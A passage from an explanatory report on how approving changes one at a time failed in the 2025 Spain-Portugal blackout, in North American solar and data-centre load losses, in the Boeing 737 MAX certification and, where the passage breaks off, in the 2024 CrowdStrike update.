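EPRI reports that operators also cut exports by reducing the output of wind and solar plants. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed less reactive power when they generated less.

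The voltage dipped during the oscillations, and operators disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. In one ten-minute period that day, they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two voltage settings on the direct-current link to France. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual actions affecting voltage that morning.

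So many actions could change the grid considerably between two runs of the security software. Public reports do not say which tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or what they showed.

According to ENTSO-E, the damping measures raised the voltage but kept it within the permitted range. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts. An operator who checked only the oscillations and the voltage would have thought the grid was in better condition than ten minutes earlier.

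### From the first losses to the collapse

In the minute after 12:32:00, before the larger disconnections, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Another 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons. Net demand on the local distribution grids rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar systems were switching off at high voltage.

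| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected several solar and wind plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
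| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected, and the collapse was complete | |

The three large disconnections add up to 2,010 megawatts. With the smaller losses in the previous minute, the total exceeded 2.5 gigawatts.

Each disconnection raised the voltage because the plants had been absorbing reactive power. EPRI says Spanish renewable plants ran at power factors between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for every megawatt it generates. If all 2,010 megawatts had been running at 0.98, the grid would have lost about 400 megavars of absorption in just over 20 seconds. The true figure was probably lower, because some plants would have been closer to 1. The disconnections also raised the voltage by reducing the flow on some transmission lines, which then consumed less reactive power. The higher voltage disconnected more plants, which raised the voltage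 further.

Automatic systems then began disconnecting customers. They worked as intended, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. According to EPRI, disconnecting customers can also reduce the flow on lines, so it may have pushed the voltage even higher. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning machines would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

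### What each party had to check

Grid operators had to keep the voltage below an upper limit, which was 420 kilovolts in Portugal. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts at times, as Spain's regulator, the CNMC, confirmed to the panel. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. At Spain's highest permitted voltage, the margin before plants could disconnect was therefore zero for some plants and five kilovolts for others.

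Even at 418 kilovolts, there was less time to respond than it seemed, because the voltage could rise quickly. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in the south-west had risen by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes. It exceeded 440 kilovolts at some points, and some customers or plants connected to the transmission grid were disconnected. EPRI found no comprehensive public report on that event.

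Wind and solar plants in Spain had to maintain a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power. A plant generating 200 megawatts and absorbing 40 megavars would absorb only 20 megavars if its output fell to 100 megawatts, even if the voltage was rising and more absorption was needed. A plant could therefore follow the rule and still make the voltage problem worse. The fault lay in Spain's operating rules, because the same equipment can often respond to voltage if the rules and settings allow it. EPRI says most grids with a high share of renewables abandoned the Spanish approach ten to twenty years ago.

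Conventional power stations did have to respond to voltage, but they met the requirement if 75% of their five-minute readings in an hour were close enough to the target. A plant could therefore miss the target for 15 minutes in every hour. Ten plants could all miss it in the same 15 minutes and each still meet the requirement. The rules didn't specify how quickly plants had to respond, and plants that fell short faced no economic consequences. The panel found that several large generators did not reach 75%.

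Plant owners and the companies that ran shared connections also had to choose protection settings. Modern Power Systems reports that a relay on the 220-kilovolt side of a transformer near Granada disconnected the transformer while its 400-kilovolt side was at only 417.9 kilovolts. EPRI thinks the voltage had probably risen too fast for the transformer's tap changer, which adjusts the voltage ratio between the two sides and typically takes 10 to 60 seconds to start adjusting. The relay may have protected the transformer correctly but endangered the grid by disconnecting it.

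At other sites, the panel found protection set to act below the required voltage, or without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass. An owner could check such a setting against its own equipment without knowing how many other plants would disconnect at a similar voltage. Rooftop solar had the same problem on a larger scale. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that many small systems switched off as the voltage rose, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the distribution companies could see most of them in real time.

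WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigating panel's finding that some owners had no fault recordings for plants that disconnected before the blackout. Investigators therefore cannot say exactly how much each mistaken setting contributed to the cascade.

### The reserve that could act within seconds

Nobody was tracking closely enough how much more reactive power each region could absorb within seconds. ENTSO-E reports that at 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to decide whether to connect each remaining reactor and then do it by hand, so the other 42% was of almost no help in the 19 seconds between the first large disconnection and the second.

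Red Eléctrica's operators knew that the south was short of plants that could control voltage. They mention the shortage in recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI, and say that the market's merit order, which normally runs the cheapest plants first, made it harder to bring in more. The recordings do not show whether the operators thought they were allowed to depart from that order. A regional minimum for fast reserves would have given them a clearer reason to do so.

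EPRI also asks why operators didn't start hydroelectric plants, many of which can start quickly, control voltage and damp oscillations. Public reports do not explain why. If enough of these plants were available, operators could have acted against the oscillations without reducing the voltage margin so much.

Europe's method for classifying grid incidents also did not flag the danger. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), a blog that reproduces part of the panel's report, shows that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The method counts this as a voltage violation only if it lasts over 30 seconds. The oscillations before the blackout met none of the criteria either. The method is meant for reporting incidents rather than running a control room, but anyone relying on it for warning signs would have missed these.

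The N-1 criterion should cover the loss of one transformer carrying 355 megawatts. But a simulation could have revealed the cascade only if it included the actual protection settings, the plants running at a fixed power factor and the speed of the voltage rise. According to EPRI, some grid operators still model small solar systems as lower demand, so their models leave out the possibility that these systems disconnect. It is not publicly known whether Red Eléctrica's model included these disconnections.

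### Faster controls and the role of human approval

The panel recommended that renewable plants respond to voltage wherever possible, that grid operators connect shunt reactors automatically, and that control room staff see their reactive power reserves in real time. It also recommended that Spain apply the usual European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, which would restore some margin between the operating limit and the voltage at which plants disconnect. It said grid operators and plant owners should check protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even those that cause no wider trouble.

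These recommendations are voluntary and rely mostly on existing technology. None of the main measures requires AI. EPRI reports that France already uses automatic switching on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

If reactors switched automatically, engineers would approve only a voltage threshold and a delay for each one, much as they do for relays. But reviewing these settings one reactor at a time could miss the combined effect. If 20 reactors of 150 megavars each had the same threshold and delay, they could all connect at once and absorb 3,000 megavars, turning a high voltage into a dangerously low one. Someone would have to test the settings together and stagger them where necessary.

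People would still make the slower decisions. The second oscillation ended about ten minutes before the final voltage rise began. Operators used some of that time to connect reactors, and with a clear measure of the remaining reserve, they could also have started more plants. Before the day began, they could have required enough voltage-controlling plants to run.

In October 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) reported tests of the first renewable plants that would respond to voltage under new rules. pv magazine reported that Red Eléctrica also warned regulators of further sudden voltage swings, which it blamed on abrupt changes in renewable output and on the response time of the plants that control voltage. Automatic control therefore helps only if it is fast enough to correct these changes.

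### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica says that it planned correctly and that generators did not do what the rules required. In June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) said it had always based its daily calculations on the assumption that every generator would meet its obligations. The company had asked in 2020 for rules that would let renewable plants respond to voltage, but the CNMC approved them only in June 2025, after the blackout. When the panel's report appeared, Red Eléctrica said it "did not fail" and that the findings showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

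However, the panel explicitly left liability to the national authorities, so it did not clear Red Eléctrica. It also found that plants had repeatedly supplied or absorbed less reactive power than expected before 28 April. It was therefore risky to assume full compliance. In a hypothetical case, a planner counts on ten generators to absorb 100 megavars each. If each absorbs only 75, the grid falls 250 megavars short, as if two and a half generators had failed. A plan that allows for the loss of only one generator would not cover that shortfall.

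The utilities blame Red Eléctrica for running the grid with too little voltage control. Endesa also argues that plants normally have a margin of 20 kilovolts, between 420 and 440, and that Spain's higher limit reduced it. The CNMC confirmed that the rules allowed 435 kilovolts, which weakens the charge that Red Eléctrica broke them but not the argument that the margin was too small.

Some of the technical support for the utilities' case relied on the utilities' own data. This includes EPRI's review and work by Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, at Comillas university in Madrid, who used unpublished data from Endesa and Iberdrola. That is a reason to compare their findings with the panel's, though it doesn't make them wrong. The panel also found reactive power reserves inadequate, but it attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including the performance of generators.

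Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, has also pointed to a single solar plant as the origin of the blackout, according to El Español's *Beatriz Corredor, contra las cuerdas* (2026), an article highly critical of Redeia's chair. The panel's finding about unstable converters in southern Spain gives that claim some support. But the panel also concluded that the oscillations did not directly cause the blackout, so a faulty plant could explain only part of it.

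According to Carbon Brief, an official Spanish inquiry in June 2025 blamed errors at conventional power stations and "bad planning" by the grid operator. In March 2026 the CNMC concluded that existing rules and tools could have prevented the blackout, without naming a culprit.

The CNMC opened 20 disciplinary cases on 17 April 2026, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). The most serious concerned Red Eléctrica's scheduling of power stations on the day of the blackout, and the other 19 concerned plants owned by Iberdrola, Endesa and other companies. The regulator stressed that the alleged breaches did not by themselves show who had caused the blackout. Red Eléctrica could be fined up to €60 million, according to Telecinco's *Red Eléctrica se enfrenta a una sanción de hasta 60 millones* (2026).

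In October, the CNMC reprimanded Red Eléctrica for failures of coordination and began a review of the relevant protocols, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026). Only Red Eléctrica, as grid operator, had to coordinate the whole Spanish transmission system, which no single generator could do. The reprimand did not settle the larger case. Earlier that month, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) had reported that the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and would leave Red Eléctrica's until last. By early December, the CNMC had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches by other companies, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

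## Solar plants and data centres approved one by one

The Spanish solar plants that disconnected within seconds of each other were separate projects, each approved individually. North American engineers had investigated similar events since 2016, first at solar plants and later at data centres. Ordinary automated controls disconnected these sites. AI matters here mainly as a source of electricity demand, because many new data centres train or run AI models.

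### What engineers test before a site connects

In a connection study, engineers add a model of the new site to their model of the grid and simulate how the two behave together. For large loads in Texas, ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) divides the study into three analyses:

- The steady-state analysis calculates line flows and voltages, both with all equipment working and after failures.
- The short-circuit analysis checks whether relays would still detect faults and whether circuit breakers could interrupt the current.
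- The stability analysis simulates the first seconds after a fault, including whether the voltage recovers and whether oscillations fade.

ESIG, an association of grid engineers, recommends a more detailed simulation for very large sites, for weak parts of the grid and for loads that rise and fall in cycles, as AI training does. This simulation calculates the electrical waveform itself in very short time steps.

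A connection study therefore covers the surrounding grid as well as the site. But the stability analysis can only show a plant disconnecting if the model of the plant includes the control that disconnects it. The developer normally supplies this model, often before choosing the final equipment, and may fill in typical values for undecided settings. Installers later configure the real equipment, and manufacturers may then update its software. Unless someone compares the finished plant with the model, the study's results may not apply to the plant that was built.

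Models of demand used to be much simpler. ESIG (2026) explains that loads were small and spread out, so approximate totals were good enough for most studies. One early model describes demand as

P = P₀ [a(V/V₀)² + b(V/V₀) + c]

where P₀ is the demand at the normal voltage V₀, V is the actual voltage, and a, b and c are shares that add up to 1. Suppose a fault briefly lowers the voltage to 30% of normal. A 100-megawatt load falls to 9 megawatts if a is 1, falls to 30 if b is 1, and stays at 100 if c is 1. In all three cases, it returns to 100 megawatts as soon as the voltage recovers. A data centre that switches to backup power falls to zero and may stay there for hours, which no choice of a, b and c can reproduce.

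### Solar plants in California and Texas

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. After one of them, the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation, even though relays had isolated the fault correctly.

NERC's investigation traced about 700 megawatts of this to inverters, the converters that solar plants use. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage, and the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz when it was actually close to 60. Their settings made them disconnect immediately. About 450 megawatts more came from inverters that stopped supplying current when the voltage was low. NERC also found that some owners had misread its standard, which required plants to stay connected within a set range. They thought it also required plants to disconnect outside that range.

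The frequency error was a common-cause failure, because many plants had inverters with the same logic. The manufacturer added a delay, and the error did not recur when another California wildfire caused faults in October 2017. About 900 megawatts of solar generation still dropped out, partly because inverters reacted to very brief voltage spikes.

A fault at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, on 9 May 2021 led to the loss of 1,112 megawatts of solar generation. Inverters that lost track of the timing of the grid's waveform accounted for 389 megawatts, the largest share, and inverters that detected high voltage accounted for another 269. On 4 June 2022, another fault near Odessa removed 1,711 megawatts of solar generation and 844 megawatts at conventional plants. The total loss was 2,555 megawatts, compared with the sudden loss of about 2,750 that the Texas grid was designed to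 withstand.

Many of the Blue Cut plants shared one faulty setting, but the Odessa plants had various weaknesses that a single voltage dip exposed all at once. Odessa would still count as a shared failure under the beta-factor model, but no single correction could have prevented it.

Simulating all the plants together might not have revealed the danger either. NERC's industry alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, reports that the models supplied for connection studies did not accurately reflect how the plants behaved. If each of 20 models wrongly shows its plant staying connected, a simulation that combines them will wrongly show all 20 staying connected.

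FERC approved a standard in July 2025 that requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through ordinary faults, almost nine years after Blue Cut.

### Data centres in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line there, and around 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how the line's settings and the data centres' settings combined to cause this.

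After a fault, a line usually reconnects automatically in case the cause was temporary, such as a lightning strike. This line was set to try three times at each end. The fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits, for a total of six within 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to 25% to 40% of normal. The relays cleared all six correctly.

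Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips with batteries or flywheels that take over instantly. Battery systems typically return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, so operators would notice only a brief drop in demand. Systems with a flywheel and a diesel engine usually keep the load on backup power until someone switches it back by hand.

Some data centres also had a control that counts voltage dips and typically moves the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until staff reconnect it. NERC staff call this "3 strikes you're out" (NERC, 2025). The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

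An engineer could have reviewed either setting on its own and found nothing wrong with it. Repeated attempts to reconnect a line restore supply quickly after temporary faults, and the counter protects computers from an unstable supply. A typical counter would not have triggered if the third dip had come more than a minute after the first. But to find this out in advance, someone would have had to know both the line's timing and the data centres' counting rule.

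The event caused no serious harm. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, and voltage rose to 7% above nominal before operators switched off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. PJM reports that seven months later, on 17 February 2025, about another 1,500 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid in the same area.

The largest transfer so far came on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts it at about 3,800 megawatts, 2.5 times the size of the 2024 event. Part of a conductor had pulled free on another 230-kilovolt line in the service area of Dominion, the local utility. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, nearly 3,000 megawatts of load left the grid first and about 1,100 more followed a minute later, which adds up to slightly more than PJM's total. The first loss raised the voltage, and the high voltage triggered the second, much as disconnections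 did in Spain. One data centre also fed power back into the fault, which a model that treats it purely as demand would not show.

| Date | Area | Lost from the grid | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Southern California | About 1,200 MW of solar generation | Wrong frequency readings; inverters that stopped supplying current at low voltage |
| May 2021 | Odessa, Texas | 1,112 MW of solar generation | Loss of timing, high-voltage protection and other causes |
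| June 2022 | Odessa, Texas | 1,711 MW of solar generation | Several, including protection against high current and sudden shifts in the waveform |
| July 2024 | Northern Virginia | About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand | Controls that count voltage dips |
| July 2026 | Northern Virginia | About 3,800 MW of data-centre demand | Sensitivity to voltage, according to early findings |

PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine of the 30 minutes allowed. Frequency had reached 60.092 hertz. The two groups of data centres affected have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts, so the loss equalled roughly 59% of their combined maximum. It was probably a larger share of the power they were drawing at the time, because they are unlikely to have been at their maximum at eight in the morning.

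### What the grid models left out

NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) says that planning studies had predicted none of the many losses of computing load that NERC had analysed since 2022. Such losses have also occurred outside Virginia. POWER Magazine (2026) cites a NERC review of 26 events in Texas in which cryptocurrency mines' consumption fell by 17% to 95% within milliseconds of an ordinary fault.

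In September 2025, NERC issued a second-level alert, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025), asking grid companies how well prepared they were. Most had not met NERC's recommendations, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026), which covered the resulting report in March. For that report, NERC examined 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load. Grid models could not predict what would happen during a disturbance for 25,504 megawatts of it, or 77%, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

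Some of the sites that make up this 77% of the load may handle faults well and stay connected, but planners cannot tell which ones. A likely reason is that many grid companies have no direct contact with the people who run the data centres. Felter, in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, lists this lack of contact among the report's findings and says it affects companies' ability to obtain data for their models.

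NERC followed on 4 May 2026 with a Level 3 alert, its highest level, which it had issued only twice before. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) set out seven actions for grid companies. They should collect each site's protection and backup settings, including the voltage at which it would reconnect. Their models should be able to show electronic loads disconnecting and reconnecting. Before a site enters service, they should compare the finished installation with its model and, where possible, test it with voltage 10% above and below normal. They should also install recorders so that investigators can see what each site did during a fault.

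NERC also wants planners to widen their definition of a "qualified change", the kind that triggers a new study after a site has connected, to include growth in demand, new settings and new uses. For example, if a cryptocurrency mine becomes an AI training centre, its connection to the grid may look the same while its pattern of demand is very different.

One action is for planners to identify credible faults after which the total loss of computing load across many sites would break their planning criteria, and to add these faults to the failures they simulate. A study of the Virginia line under the N-1 criterion would normally remove only the line, but with this addition it would remove 1,500 megawatts of demand at the same time.

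Companies had to tell NERC by 3 August what they had done, but there is no penalty for ignoring the seven actions.

### From voluntary advice to mandatory standards

FERC's order of 16 July 2026 made NERC's voluntary timetable mandatory. According to POWER Magazine, NERC had to file its first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. It also had to propose criteria for registering the companies behind these loads. Until then, data centres had mostly counted as ordinary customers, and the standards applied to the grid companies that served them. Registration would make some data-centre companies directly responsible for meeting reliability standards.

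According to Wharton, PJM expected the first standards to require grid companies to set connection requirements for computing sites, and planners to specify the model data they need, including data on how each site trips, rides through faults and recovers. They would not set a minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected or return quickly after a fault. NERC's working group on large loads published a draft white paper on such a minimum on 30 July, and PJM expected it to become part of a standard in 2027.

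NERC also raised its draft threshold for registration. In April, it proposed registering sites with at least 20 megawatts of computing load connected at 60 kilovolts or more (Dharmawardena, 2026, *Large Loads Action Plan*). By August, the minimums were 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. The April draft would have covered the nine neighbouring 45-megawatt data centres in the earlier example, but the August draft would not. A higher threshold reduces paperwork for small sites, and the largest sites probably account for most of the load in Virginia.

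The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM had said after the July event that it was considering stricter requirements of its own.

### The data-centre industry's objections

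The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should recognise the essential role of data centres, reflect the technical limits of their equipment, and not single out one industry.

The technical objection is partly valid. A data centre has good reason to switch to batteries when the voltage falls to 25% of normal, but it does not have to stay on backup power for hours after a fault that lasted a twentieth of a second. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said of the July 2026 event that data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after a normally cleared fault, and that they were disconnecting too early. NERC's draft white paper covers both how a site rides through a dip and how its demand recovers afterwards, which leaves room for a brief switch to batteries. Changing a counter's setting may be cheap, but replacing a flywheel system that staff have to reset by hand probably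 isn't, so the objection is stronger for existing sites than for new ones.

The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to assess. NERC itself says that oil and gas loads have caused similar incidents, and a rule for computing sites would not cover those loads. But data centres have had few duties compared with power plants. By March 2026, 11 NERC standards applied to a newly covered group of inverter-based plants, some as small as 20 megavolt-amperes, while large loads had no comparable set (ESIG, 2026).

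Data-centre owners also have little reason of their own to change their backup systems' settings. In the Virginia events, these systems did what their owners had bought them to do. As POWER Magazine points out, the rise in frequency and voltage on the grid does not appear as a problem in a data centre's own records. The grid company bears the risk from settings that its customer controls, which is a good argument for a binding duty, though not for any particular limit.

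### Better reviews of each site, or a review of the fleet

Most of the new rules improve the review of individual changes by giving the reviewer a better model of each site and, from 2027, probably a minimum standard for how the site must behave.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Connection requirements and model data | Passed NERC's ballot in October 2026 | Each site |
| Minimum ride-through | Expected in a NERC standard in 2027 | Each site |
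| New study after a change of use or settings | Voluntary, under the May alert | Each site, after it connects |
| Simulating the combined loss of computing load | Voluntary, under the May alert | A whole area |
| Studying several applications together | Recommended by ESIG | A group of new sites |

These repairs also matter for the fleet, because planners cannot work out the combined behaviour of 50 sites without knowing how each one behaves. Simulating the combined load would have been little use while 77% of it was unpredictable.

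But a duty on each site does not limit the total loss. Suppose an area can safely lose 2,500 megawatts of demand at once, and 300-megawatt data centres apply to connect there. If a fault moves 60% of their load to backup power, each site adds 180 megawatts to the possible loss. Thirteen sites could remove 2,340 megawatts, and a fourteenth would take the total to 2,520, over the limit. A ride-through rule that halves the share to 30% would let the area accept 27 sites, but a twenty-eighth would again take the total to 2,520, even if every site complied. These figures are invented, apart from the 60%, which is close to the estimate for July 2026.

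A uniform minimum could create a common-cause failure. If the rule required sites to ride through dips of up to 150 milliseconds, many owners might set their controls to disconnect just after that. A fault that lasted 200 milliseconds because of a slow breaker could then disconnect all of those sites at once. Planners could reduce this risk by asking some sites to stay connected for longer. The draft white paper would allow stricter local requirements where a grid analysis shows they are needed, but someone would have to do that analysis for the whole area, not just for the next applicant.

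Studying applications in groups would help with sites that apply at the same time. ESIG's *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* recommends group studies because poor coordination between grid companies leaves them with an inconsistent view of cumulative effects. The model would still need to include existing sites with their current settings, and the study would not cover changes made after it ends. In Texas, ERCOT has a simpler way of counting sites together. It requires better monitoring when the facilities behind one substation exceed 25 megawatts in total, even if each is well below ERCOT's threshold for a large load.

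NERC's May alert comes closest to a limit for a whole area. In it, NERC asks planners to evaluate how much more load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable. The draft sent to NERC's board in April specified a study of this margin at least once a year, but the final text gives no interval. The change may make little difference, because planners already assess their grids every year under another NERC standard. In Virginia, though, the largest transfer grew from 1,500 to 3,800 megawatts between February 2025 and July 2026, so even a yearly estimate could be badly out of date by the time a planner used it to approve the next site.

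## Two failures outside the grid: the Boeing 737 MAX and the CrowdStrike update

Aviation regulators and software companies also review changes one at a time, and investigators have documented two of their failures in unusual detail. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators had certified the model mainly by examining how it differed from its predecessor. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers.

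Both failures involved ordinary automation, not decisions by a learning system. The flight-control software on the 737 MAX followed fixed rules. CrowdStrike's product contains trained AI models, but the company says the faulty content was separate from them.

### How regulators certify a changed aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as a new version of that design under its Changed Product Rule. The rule requires the manufacturer to show that the changed parts, and any parts the changes affect, meet current safety requirements. The manufacturer can ask for exceptions, for example where meeting a current requirement would be impractical or add little safety. Unaffected parts keep their earlier approval.

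This saves a lot of work, and decades of safe flights are good evidence for a design. After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, which worked for discrete changes but did not adequately cover cumulative effects or interactions between systems. Boeing had presented each change separately, together with the parts it affected, and had done several of its risk analyses mostly on single changes or subsystems.

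### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were retracted, and a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

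At first MCAS worked only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds, to improve how the aircraft behaved close to a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this change through revisions of the software requirements. Boeing analysed failures for Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the reviewers saw no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots try the extended function in a simulator and kept the same hazard rating. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, so it did not change the formal safety assessment.

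The extended function could also move the stabilizer much further. The limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to a newspaper report on the Indonesian crash investigation, copied in the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. AirInsight quotes the investigators' final report, which confirms the higher figure.

The higher limit made the speed of the pilot's response much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. Under the old limit, a single activation would have ended after 2.2 seconds, so a pilot who took longer than four seconds would have faced no more movement than one who responded in four. Under the new limit, an activation could last 9.3 seconds and move the stabilizer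 more than twice as far as it would in four seconds.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

The four seconds allowed one second to notice the problem and three to react. These figures came from FAA guidance for test flights, on which the pilot knows which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported them, and it cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

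Boeing's simulator tests also left out much of what a real crew would face. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the wrong sensor reading that might trigger it. On the two flights that crashed, the wrong reading also set off the stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. The crews had to find the stabilizer problem among several other warnings.

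On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's balance each time. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told them to cut the power to the stabilizer motor, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The NTSB found that this crew and the crews of the two flights that crashed responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

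The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and none of the changes affected it, so it fell outside the review of "change and areas affected by the change". But a wrong reading could now push the nose down as well as set off warnings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that reviewers also examine "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensor.

Boeing's aircraft-level study of sensor failures covered only the worst combination, with one sensor lost and the other giving wrong readings. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS. The study therefore didn't cover what a single sensor giving wrong readings could do with MCAS installed.

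### A weak rule or a careless review?

Part of the failure came from poor communication, which a better rule might not have prevented. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS. According to Courthouse News, FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* recounts that the FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

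The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, and its own office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. A thorough review of this one change might therefore have been enough.

Still, the rule did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the aircraft. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found the FAA's guidance inadequate for adding new technology to existing models. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", according to WHYY's *Congressional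 inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

### What changed in aviation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA and other authorities evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crews. Reviewers would assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. The depth of the analysis would depend on how much the change matters to the aircraft, so a new reading lamp would need less study than new flight-control software.

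In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew. It also required the FAA to reconsider how it approves changed aircraft. In 2024 the FAA updated its general rule on system safety assessments, as the international panel had urged.

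The aircraft changed sooner than the rules did. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the MAX. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time they show a steep angle. But in June 2026 the Department of Transportation OIG still listed its recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as open, about five years after making it.

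### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for attacks on a computer. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. New versions of the program go through long testing, including certification by Microsoft. More often, the company updates Falcon by releasing files with new detection rules, which leave the program unchanged, much as a vendor might replace the weights of a switching model without changing its version number.

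CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a faulty file passed the checks:

1. In February 2024, the company released a program version that supported a new type of rule. A definition file said these rules used 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it.
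3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input.
4. An automatic validator compared the rules with the definition file. Both assumed 21 inputs, so the rules passed.
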